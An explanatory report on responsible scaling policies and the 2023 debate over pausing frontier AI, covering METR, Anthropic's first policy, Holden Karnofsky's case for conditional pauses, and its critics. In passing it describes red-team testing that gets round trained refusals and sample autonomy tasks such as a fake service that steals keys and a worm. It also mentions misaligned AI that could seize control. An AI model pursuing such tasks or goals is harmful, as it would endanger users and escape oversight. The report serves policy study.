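# Responsible scaling policies and if-then commitments as an alternative to pausing AI development

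## Pauses, responsible scaling policies and if-then commitments

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published policy in which an AI developer commits to keeping its safeguards ahead of its models' capabilities, and to holding back the next model if the safeguards are not ready. RSPs consist of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave their general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development as long as that takes. The first RSP appeared in September 2023, six months after an open letter called on developers to immediately stop training more powerful systems. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have disagreed ever since about whether a promise to stop later, under stated conditions, brings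 a pause closer or delays it.

### Models, weights and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2023 the term covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Both are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. "Scaling" means making such models more capable, either by using more computing power ("compute") to train them or by improving the algorithms.

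A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its protections. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic (2023) conceded in its first RSP that further training could almost certainly undo this for less than 1% of the original training cost. RSPs therefore address theft of the weights as well as misuse by ordinary users.

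A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause catastrophic harm, such as guiding a novice in making a weapon. Testers want to know what the model can do at its best, so they look for the most effective prompts and tools and try to get round its trained refusals. A model that fails may still have the ability if the testers did not find the way to bring it out, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do. Success can also mislead if the model has memorised similar tasks from its training data.

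### The call for an immediate pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

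The letter would have let developers keep improving existing systems during the pause, and the signatories wanted them to put more effort into making those systems accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Governments would meanwhile set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and decide who was liable for harm. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but gave no specific test for ending it, just the general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

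In a passage that anticipates the later debate, the signatories cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the compute they used. The signatories agreed and said that point had arrived. OpenAI had in effect accepted the case for a slowdown under some future condition, but it hadn't said what the condition was, so nobody could tell from its statement whether the signatories were right about the timing.

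After the letter, developers kept training more powerful models and no government imposed a moratorium. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. By August 2026, the letter had 31,810 signatures and the statement had 134,015.

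### METR and the idea of responsible scaling

If the pause had begun on the day of the letter, its minimum term would have ended on 22 September 2023, three days after Anthropic's RSP took effect. The framework behind the RSP came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous capabilities and later became the independent nonprofit METR. The team published its own account of the framework a week after Anthropic's policy.

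METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things that a good policy should cover. The developer should specify which observations would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, and which protections it relies on until then. It should have a procedure for catching warning signs promptly, and be prepared to pause if a model passes these limits and the protections cannot be improved quickly. It should also let outsiders check that it does all this, and avoid changing the policy hastily or opaquely.

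METR illustrated the mechanism with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need to be sure that no user could get this help and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. The developer could not deploy the model, even to its own staff, unless it was sure that users could not get the help. If it was not sure that the weights were safe from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the automation of AI research, METR thought that adequate protection might require advances in basic science that nobody could schedule, so a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause.

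METR expected RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the evaluations were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where the fears proved overblown. The argument depends heavily on the evaluations. METR admitted that the science behind them was very new, and it could not promise tests that would reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

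Competition posed another difficulty, because cautious developers might slow down while careless ones pressed ahead, which could leave the world worse off. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer stop honouring its commitments in such a case. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

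METR presented RSPs as a first step that companies could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It did not consider RSPs a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause that could work globally and reliably. It edited the page in October 2023 because some readers had worried that it would imply otherwise.

### Anthropic's first policy

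Anthropic based its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are levels of required safeguards, which rise with a model's capabilities, though people also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

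| Element | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0 (September 2023) |
|---|---|
| Levels | ASL-1: no meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program. ASL-2: early signs of dangerous capabilities, too weak or unreliable to add much risk; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here. ASL-3: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy. ASL-4: to be defined before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model. |
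| Tests | Evaluations for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. |
| Required safeguards | For ASL-3, security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, before training such a model. Before deployment, testing by world-class experts who try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it, plus automated detection of misuse. |
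| Pause | If a test triggers and the security measures for the next level are not ready, Anthropic stops training. If the deployment measures are not ready, it delays the release. |

"Effective compute" counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Frequent testing is slow and expensive, so a model might become dangerous in the fourfold interval between two tests. Anthropic therefore aimed to make each test trigger early, when effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model just short of the trigger at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, leaving a margin of 1.5 times while the testers did their work.

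This margin proved hard to establish. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to demonstrate the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal in every case, but the problem with the buffer was more serious than the missed date because the whole testing schedule depended on the buffer.

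The Anthropic policy included sample tests for autonomy, which give an idea of what "low-level" meant. One task was to set up a convincing copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads by itself, and get it onto poorly protected machines. Each task would take a human expert about two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the threshold. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to replace them. It had no comparable published test for biological weapons, only a plan to develop one with outside experts.

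After an alarm, Anthropic's own analysis determined the next step. If the next level's security measures were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and examine the model. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

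So the same company wrote the tests, ran them and decided whether an alarm was false. But the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies, and a designated officer had to report to both every quarter. External audits appeared only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4. The policy also had an emergency provision, narrower than METR's escape clause. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

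Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to British proposals, described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The commitment did not depend on competitors doing the same. The company also expected it to be an incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further scaling. Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026.

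### Stopping now, stopping later, or neither

An unconditional pause starts immediately, whatever tests of current models show. Developers give up their next, more capable model, and governments must be willing to compel any that refuse. Someone must later decide when training may resume, and the principle in the 2023 letter would put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

A conditional pause lets a developer keep training models for now. In the meantime, the developer has to set thresholds, run evaluations and start building safeguards, which costs money but doesn't require giving up the next model. It has to pause only if an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards are ready. That would be a large sacrifice, because by then the developer may have a valuable product nearly finished and competitors close behind.

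Continuing development without either kind of pause requires no commitment today. A developer may still test and protect its models, and may later decide to stop. But it will not have said in advance what would make it stop, so outsiders will have no promise to hold it to.

Most of the appeal of a conditional pause, and most of the suspicion about it, comes from how little it requires of developers at the start. It can replace an immediate pause only if companies and governments that would have refused one accept it, the tests detect the dangerous capability in time, and developers then do what they promised. Someone who would prefer to stop today can still support a conditional pause as the best available option, which is roughly the position of the person most closely associated with the idea.

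### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky came to AI policy from philanthropy. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, with safety standards among his interests. That July, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that Berger, his co-CEO since 2021, would run the organisation alone. Karnofsky stayed on as Director of AI Strategy. During this period he helped METR with the framing and language of RSPs, and in October 2023 he argued for conditional pauses.

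Karnofsky next joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as a visiting scholar on 29 April 2024 (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He planned to study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect early warning signs of them, and what protective measures they would require.

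In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its RSP. The company did not announce the appointment, which *Fortune* reported the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Karnofsky is married to Amodei and is a former roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic gave his title as "member of technical staff" and said that he reported to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Readers of his arguments may want to allow for these ties, though he had argued for conditional commitments for more than a year before joining the company.

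Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky's work there and the grants of that period came before the change.

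## Karnofsky's October 2023 argument for conditional pauses

On 27 October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic's RSP took effect, Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready*. Several people had told him that, given his work on RSPs, he should say publicly whether he favoured a pause. Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He still focused on conditional pauses because too few people shared his view of the danger to win the pause he wanted, and he was unsure whether the weaker pauses that campaigners might win would do any good.

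### Why he would have paused

Karnofsky generally expects scientific progress to be good and worries about it to prove overblown. He made exceptions for AI and for advances in biology that could help someone build a bioweapon, because change in both fields could be unusually rapid and radical. He put at between 10% and 90%, which he summarized as "above 10%", the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) or of something broadly similar. The estimate assumes that developers build sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon, on something like the path they were following in 2023.

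He also saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within a few years. Karnofsky did not multiply the two figures, but if each is 10%, the chance that such AI arrives soon and leads to such an outcome is 1%. If the risk of that outcome is 90% instead, the combined chance is 9%. So a reader can accept the premises and still think the near future will probably go well. The case for pausing depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could prepare for it in time.

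Karnofsky thought that if transformative AI came quickly, nobody could have adequate protections ready in time. Security good enough to protect a model's weights might take years to build. Alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the intended aims, needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, and even decades of hard work might not be enough.

Karnofsky had not wanted a pause a few years earlier, but by 2023 he did. Researchers could already learn a great deal about alignment by studying existing models, which weakened the case for delaying a pause until better ones existed. It was also hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a model that could cause a catastrophe, or that post-training enhancements would. These enhancements, such as better fine-tuning or new tools, get more out of an existing model without an expensive new training run. They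 also make theft more serious, because a stolen model that spreads widely may become more dangerous years later. Karnofsky concluded that training a model even slightly larger than the current best added appreciably to the risk.

### The pause he would have chosen

Karnofsky's ideal pause would go much further than the one in the 2023 open letter. It would be global, regulation would back it, and it would stop three kinds of work:

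- general improvement of AI beyond the state of the art, including by scaling up large language models;
- production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips;
- research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to general improvement.

Developers could still make AI better at particular things, such as search or resisting attempts to bypass its refusals. Karnofsky conceded that no policy could perfectly separate permitted improvements from prohibited ones.

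The pause would end when it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before developers went beyond that distance. Karnofsky found it plausible that the world should spend decades or more either paused or moving in small steps with pauses between them. Each step would require enough scientific understanding of AI to catch early warning signs quickly.

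An RSP relies on the same ability to catch warning signs, but lets development continue before anyone has that ability. Gaps in the tests therefore let the developer continue, unless the policy also requires it to show that its tests are adequate.

### Four kinds of partial pause

Karnofsky had doubts about what a campaign for this pause would achieve. He thought it might produce a "partial pause", and he described four versions.

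In one version, some countries pause and others do not, and many researchers move to the countries where they can keep scaling. *Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023), a summary of a debate on pausing held the previous month, quotes a longer list of such effects from the AI researcher Nora Belrose. She pointed out that researchers could also work remotely for laboratories abroad, and that the least safety-conscious would be the most likely to do so. Governments outside the pause would also have a reason to invest heavily in AI while their rivals paused.

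Another version is a temporary ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict work on hardware, algorithms or post-training enhancements. Improvements accumulate during the ban, and when it ends, every developer can use them all at once in large runs. Alexander calls this a compute overhang. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better hardware and algorithms let developers use four times as much effective compute each year. After a three-year ban, they could jump to a model with 64 times as much. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations after every fourfold increase, so the jump contains three of those steps. All three would fall within a single training run, whereas without the ban testers would have had about a year between steps.

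Karnofsky listed several ways such a ban could end too early. Developers might find a way of scaling that the rules did not cover, governments might accept protective measures that looked attractive but were insufficient, or the public might decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. In each case, he feared that progress would then be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense than if there had been no pause. A ban that also held back hardware and algorithms would lead to a smaller jump when it ended, which helps to explain why his ideal pause covered both.

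Regulation might also be so badly designed, or so full of loopholes, that compliance became a matter of honour. People who worried about the risks would then drop out of AI development while people who worried less raced ahead, and protective measures would fall even further behind capabilities. Karnofsky expected the same result if a campaign won no regulation at all, or won rules aimed at the wrong activity, such as limits on deploying large language models but none on training them. (A thief can steal the weights of a model that its developer never deployed.)

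In an earlier comment, collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky wrote that partial progress towards stopping AI development was worse than none if it slowed the relatively cautious players and not the others. By October 2023 he said only that it was much harder to judge whether partial pauses would be good.

Voluntary conditional pauses could also lead cautious developers to drop out. METR's escape clause was meant for this case, but it avoids the problem by letting the developer continue instead of pausing.

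### Two imagined cases

To show where his uncertainty lay, Karnofsky described two pauses that a campaign might win in the United States.

| | Moratorium by legislation | Pause by executive order |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training runs above a compute threshold in line with the best current models | Scaling |
| How long it would last | Implicitly, until there was a convincing, science-backed way of bounding the risks | Probably until the other party took power and revoked it |
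| Support and enforcement | Broad public support, though not necessarily overwhelming; possibly weak enforcement at first | Spotty enforcement |
| Hardware and algorithms | Possibly untouched | Untouched |
| Karnofsky's verdict | Probably good, with "very low confidence" | Bad, but also a guess |

A US pause imposed by legislation and one imposed by executive order would both be partial and could leave a compute overhang, but they would differ in how long they lasted and why they ended. Karnofsky hoped that legislation would show other countries how seriously the US took the threat, which could lead to international enforcement and faster work on protective measures. If the next president revoked an executive order, the pause would leave little time for that work and would end regardless of whether the work was finished.

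Peter Wildeford, commenting on *We're Not Ready*, doubted that a president could legally stop scaling by executive order. Another commenter replied that such orders sometimes take effect even when their legal basis is weak, though he too thought this one unlikely.

The legislated moratorium is fairly close to the one proposed in the 2023 letter, so Karnofsky had no objection in principle to an imperfect pause of that sort. He was undecided about whether to spend his time campaigning for it, or for any other particular policy. He thought somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised and which partial victories were likely. He wrote the post partly to make sure that nobody mistook his silence for opposition.

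### The coalition argument

Karnofsky thought that views on AI risk varied too widely for a large coalition to form around his preferred pause. He described three groups who would reject it:

- people who find the risks far off, far-fetched or ridiculous;
- people who think that the risks may be real and near, but that security and alignment will improve fast enough, partly because researchers can do better alignment work with more advanced models;
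- people who think that the risks are real and near but perhaps small, and who care more about keeping the US ahead of other countries.

Karnofsky thought people in all three groups should support RSPs. He did not explain each group's reasons separately, but METR had already made the argument for people who think the fears are overblown, and people who trust safeguards to improve can expect them to be ready in time. Neither group expects that anyone will have to pause development.

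The group that puts American leadership first is harder to win over. A conditional pause could require an American company to stop just when its best model becomes most valuable, both commercially and militarily. This group would want an escape clause, and the more generous the clause, the less useful the promise would be to someone like Karnofsky. His argument is therefore strongest as a prediction about people who think the condition will never be met, who have also thought least about what they would do if it were.

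Karnofsky expected a broader consensus to make it easier to get well-designed and well-enforced regulation. He considered such regulation necessary and thought it should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He also doubted that anyone could design good regulation at the first attempt, and thought even his own ideal pause would be hugely challenging to work out in detail. RSPs let companies make a first attempt, learn from its faults and revise it.

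Karnofsky put most weight on getting people to agree that the world needs to prepare for a pause. Someone who accepts that certain conditions would justify one has not ruled out others, so campaigners could add conditions or tighten them later. But whoever can tighten a condition can usually loosen it too. The argument holds only if something, such as mounting evidence of danger or public pressure, pushes revisions towards caution strongly enough to outweigh the cost of stopping, which grows as the models become more valuable. Anthropic loosened its own commitments in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to pause.

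Some readers also objected to the word "compromise" in Karnofsky's description of RSPs. All three of the groups he described were less worried than he was, and one critic saw little point in a compromise that ignored everyone who was more worried. Karnofsky replied that this was intentional, because he thought agreement with people who wanted less caution was the most likely route to progress as things stood.

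### Allied arguments

Karnofsky's argument followed the *AI Pause Debate*, a series of posts published in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and listed on its page *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The contributors were researchers and campaigners who thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about stopping it. According to Alexander, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. He thought the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for something else.

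An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory contributed *Aim for Conditional AI Pauses*, which Alexander groups with what he calls the "surgical pause". Supporters of this idea argue that a pause is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers can then use the extra time to experiment on the most advanced models. They say the pause should be slightly shorter than the lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years. Perhaps nobody will know when that moment has come or how long the lead is, so supporters suggest being very conservative about both.

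The anonymous researcher added that a conditional pause is easier to introduce because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and that the will to pause should grow as evidence of danger becomes clearer. Karnofsky agreed with the political part of this reasoning but not with the preference for waiting, since he thought the models of 2023 already gave alignment researchers plenty to study. Unlike Karnofsky, the researcher would have chosen a conditional pause over a temporary unconditional one even if both had been achievable.

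Two weeks before Karnofsky's post, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that RSPs were the right way to pursue a pause. He disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He welcomed the public campaign for a pause but complained that it lacked a concrete policy. Hubinger reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic for now, because companies and governments give up possible future gains far more readily than present ones. He thought even a full stop would most likely happen through an RSP whose conditions were practically impossible to meet.

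Hubinger's plan depended on capability evaluations and on what he called safety evaluations, which measure whether a model would try to do something it can do. He believed testers could already do capability evaluations reliably, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but admitted that nobody could yet do safety evaluations. Companies would begin with capability evaluations, and governments would turn the policies into law. By the time models might be able to seize control, developers would have to prove that they understood their models' inner workings well enough to spot anything the other tests had missed. A developer that could not prove this would have to stop.

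Commenters on *RSPs are pauses done right* disputed both halves of the argument. One wrote that a pause might have to last until scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build safe AI. Because nobody can turn that condition into a test today, the commenter argued, a call for a pause has to stay vague. Another doubted that capability evaluations were as reliable as Hubinger said, because testers would need methods for drawing out a model's abilities that are as good as any invented later. Karnofsky's premise about post-training enhancements supports this objection, because if later improvements can make an existing model dangerous, testing it today cannot show that it will stay safe.

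In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post found it mostly reasonable but thought it should have stressed regulation more. The reviewer thought RSPs might be "pauses done right" if international regulation enforced them, but not if they were voluntary. This distinction affects Karnofsky's argument less, because he had said outright that RSPs alone were not enough. But both arguments depended on governments following the companies' lead, and the reviewer noted that by 2025 the political climate made durable regulation of that kind doubtful.

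Matthew Barnett, a contributor to the September debate, worried about a pause that nobody could end, whereas Karnofsky and Hubinger both worried about losing the chance of a good one. He cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering, and regulators so strict that nuclear power plant construction practically ceased for decades. According to Alexander's summary of Barnett's case, an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse and release the compute overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to hold.

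Karnofsky thought a pause of several decades could be the right outcome, so he would not object to a pause for its length alone. The disagreement is partly about what the world loses by going without advanced AI. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century from other causes, chiefly engineered pathogens. Someone with those estimates will want short, well-timed pauses and will fear long ones. Barnett's warning also applies to conditional pauses, since a developer that stops because it lacks adequate safeguards may never learn how to build them.

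### Objections to Karnofsky

In the most popular early comment on *We're Not Ready*, Geoffrey Miller disputed the assumption behind the coalition argument. He wrote that surveys suggested considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. He added that campaigners did not need regulation, because moral disapproval of AI research could shut the industry down informally, without the loopholes of a law. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that AI companies were already too powerful for that. Miller replied that they employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion, and that successful moral campaigns had usually started as an informal backlash.

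Ryan Greenblatt accepted that the public might back a pause on scaling but doubted that it would back one that included hardware. He thought such a pause would, over ten years or more, probably dismantle Nvidia and badly damage the chip manufacturer TSMC, with large job losses and a fall in the stock market. This objection supports Karnofsky's pessimism about the ideal pause, but it does not apply to the legislated moratorium, which would not restrict hardware production. Karnofsky himself called that moratorium probably good, and it needed only broad support. If Miller was right about public opinion, the moratorium was a more realistic goal than the coalition argument implied, and the case for concentrating on conditional pauses was weaker.

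Another objection, raised by a defender of the 2023 letter in a comment on Hubinger's post, is that a company would end its pause once it believed its own model was safe. The same competition that drives scaling would discourage the company from pausing, and then encourage it to resume as early as possible. The letter would have required developers to satisfy outsiders before continuing. Karnofsky would presumably answer that regulation should eventually do the same. Until it does, the developer, which has the most to lose from a pause, decides when the pause ends, as Anthropic's first policy provided.

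Greg Colbourn found the first half of Karnofsky's post, *We're Not Ready*, very close to his own views and wondered how far a conflict of interest explained the second half. Karnofsky had opened the post by disclosing his marriage and, through his wife, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In other comments, he said that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. He declined to disclose the size of her holding. He later explained that she did not plan to divest fully, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling them would change little, since nobody married to the president of a company could claim to be impartial about it. He objected, however, to readers inferring his opinion on a specific issue from his marriage, and said they had been wrong more than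 once.

Karnofsky's conflict of interest matters more for some parts of his argument than for others. His risk estimate and his wish for an immediate global pause run against his family's financial interest, so the conflict gives readers little reason to discount them. His conclusion that developers may continue for now under conditions they write themselves suits Anthropic very well. That conclusion rests on predictions about what campaigns can win and which coalitions will form. There was little evidence on these questions, so he had to rely mostly on judgement, which a conflict of interest can easily affect without anyone noticing.

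### When the conditional route beats an immediate pause

A simple calculation helps show where these disagreements matter. The chance that a conditional pause stops development in time is adoption × detection × compliance, where each term is the probability of that step if the earlier ones succeed. An immediate pause does not depend on a test finding danger, so its chance is adoption × compliance. The numbers below are invented for this report.

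| Scenario | Conditional pause | Immediate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Few people will accept an immediate pause | 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6% | 5% × 80% = 4% |
| As above, but tests and compliance are poor | 60% × 30% × 20% = 3.6% | 5% × 80% = 4% |
| As in the top row, but the public strongly backs an immediate pause | 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6% | 30% × 80% = 24% |
| As in the top row, but a generous escape clause makes the promise easier to accept and to abandon | 90% × 60% × 30% = 16.2% | 5% × 80% = 4% |

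When an immediate pause is very unlikely, a conditional pause can have the better chance of success even with mediocre tests and mediocre compliance. In the top row, it would still have the better chance if detection and compliance were only 26% each. If Miller was right about public support, detection and compliance would each have to exceed 63%. The escape clause attracts more supporters but lowers the chance of success, because it halves compliance and raises adoption by only 50%.

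The sums leave out Karnofsky's main worry about partial pauses, which was that a half-successful campaign could leave the world in greater danger. They are based on the assumption that a failed campaign is no worse than no campaign. His worry favours the conditional route, although a voluntary conditional pause that binds only cautious companies partly shares this drawback.

The two routes may also affect each other. In the scenario with strong public support, RSPs might reassure governments and so halve the chance of a successful immediate pause from 24% to 12%. If the conditional pause then had a 21.6% chance as a fallback, the total would be 12% plus 21.6% of the remaining 88%, or about 31%, which is better than 24%. With poor tests and poor compliance, the fallback would have only a 3.6% chance, and the total would drop to about 15%. Most of the critics who said in 2023 that RSPs would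 crowd out regulation or a pause also distrusted the tests and the companies' promises, so they had the most reason to worry.

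## The 2023 campaign against responsible scaling

The British government took up responsible scaling within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. It was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), which the company also sent as a letter on 5 October, has as its first heading "Responsible Capability Scaling", the government's name for the idea. The summit programme of 16 October, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included a roundtable on what frontier developers should do "to scale responsibly".

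That question assumed that developers would scale. A new campaign group, ControlAI, wanted to stop governments from endorsing the assumption.

### The campaign and the summit's documents

ControlAI formed in October 2023. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had argued against larger models in interviews and public hearings. Leahy objected that responsible scaling let politicians claim they had acted.

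Five days before the summit, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine practices for developers to consider. The first is responsible capability scaling, though the order was not a ranking. This practice followed the same if-then pattern as Anthropic's policy, including preparations to pause, but a developer would also tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold. According to the UK Government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the practices were a point of reference and not policy that anyone had to enact. Six companies published their own policies the same day.

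ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the group kept any endorsement of scaling or scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué. The final text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains no such endorsement. It acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce it, but never mentions scaling. Whether the campaign was responsible is less clear. *Fortune* (2023) reported on a near-final draft on 19 October, and the passages it quoted on frontier risks and safety testing are close to the final wording. ControlAI does not cite a draft that endorsed scaling, so there may never have been an endorsement to remove.

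ControlAI also claims to have "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies, so thoroughly that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak refused to use the term when asked. It gives no date or wording for that exchange. The countries' joint declaration did leave scaling policies out, but the summit's other documents contradict the broader claim. Donelan herself chaired the roundtable on scaling. Its conclusions, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), credit companies with "significant progress" on safety policies, including capability scaling policies, and call for further work within months. In the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants welcome the paper that described responsible capability scaling and press every frontier developer to publish such policies.

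Two roundtables discussed the critics' question. The one on scaling recorded "a continuing debate" about how far developers should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. The one on losing control of AI suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development. The documents don't connect either passage to ControlAI.

ControlAI's description of its opponents was also inaccurate in places. It wrote that the policies would let companies scale "without limits or guardrails", although both Anthropic's policy and the government's paper provided for a pause. It also wrote that the major laboratories put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–25%. That figure came from one chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was talking about a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

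Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had graded its possible outcomes in *Taking control*. An "adequate" result required everyone attending to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk, and to agree in principle to limit scaling and require proof of safety. The declaration did none of this, so by this standard the summit was "insufficient", despite the successes ControlAI later claimed. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary sympathetic to regulation, was more positive. It counted the company policies as a real achievement because outsiders could now compare them and press for improvements or for laws.

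### Three claims behind "delay tactic"

Critics of RSPs are often taken to mean that the policies were a delay tactic. Neither ControlAI's account of its campaign nor the three main critiques of October 2023 used that phrase, which can refer to three different claims:

- **RSPs postpone regulation.** Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and posted under the name simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, expected companies to get a weak version of the framework into law. Leahy's remark about politicians points the same way.
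- **RSPs postpone a pause.** Leahy and his co-author Gabe argued that public support for RSPs made people who wanted to stop immediately look like extremists.
- **RSPs make further scaling look approved.** This was ControlAI's main complaint about the summit. Campos made it about the name "responsible scaling", which the physicist Max Tegmark, in a remark that Miotti and Wasil quote, compared to "clean coal".

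The third claim can be true even if the other two are false. A government could pass strict laws and still give the public too much confidence in the models those laws allow.

### Whether RSPs postpone regulation

Campos expected companies to argue that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation or national competitiveness. Policymakers would struggle to tell a weak RSP from a strong one, because the differences lay in technical details and no RSP stated how much risk it allowed. If dangerous models were only a few years away, governments might not have time to replace a bad law with a better one.

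A commenter who supported RSPs replied that this was the real disagreement and that Campos had given it only one short paragraph. The commenter agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but expected early rules based on them to make stricter rules easier to pass. The commenter also expected repeated opportunities to legislate as AI became more important to the economy. Neither prediction could be tested in 2023.

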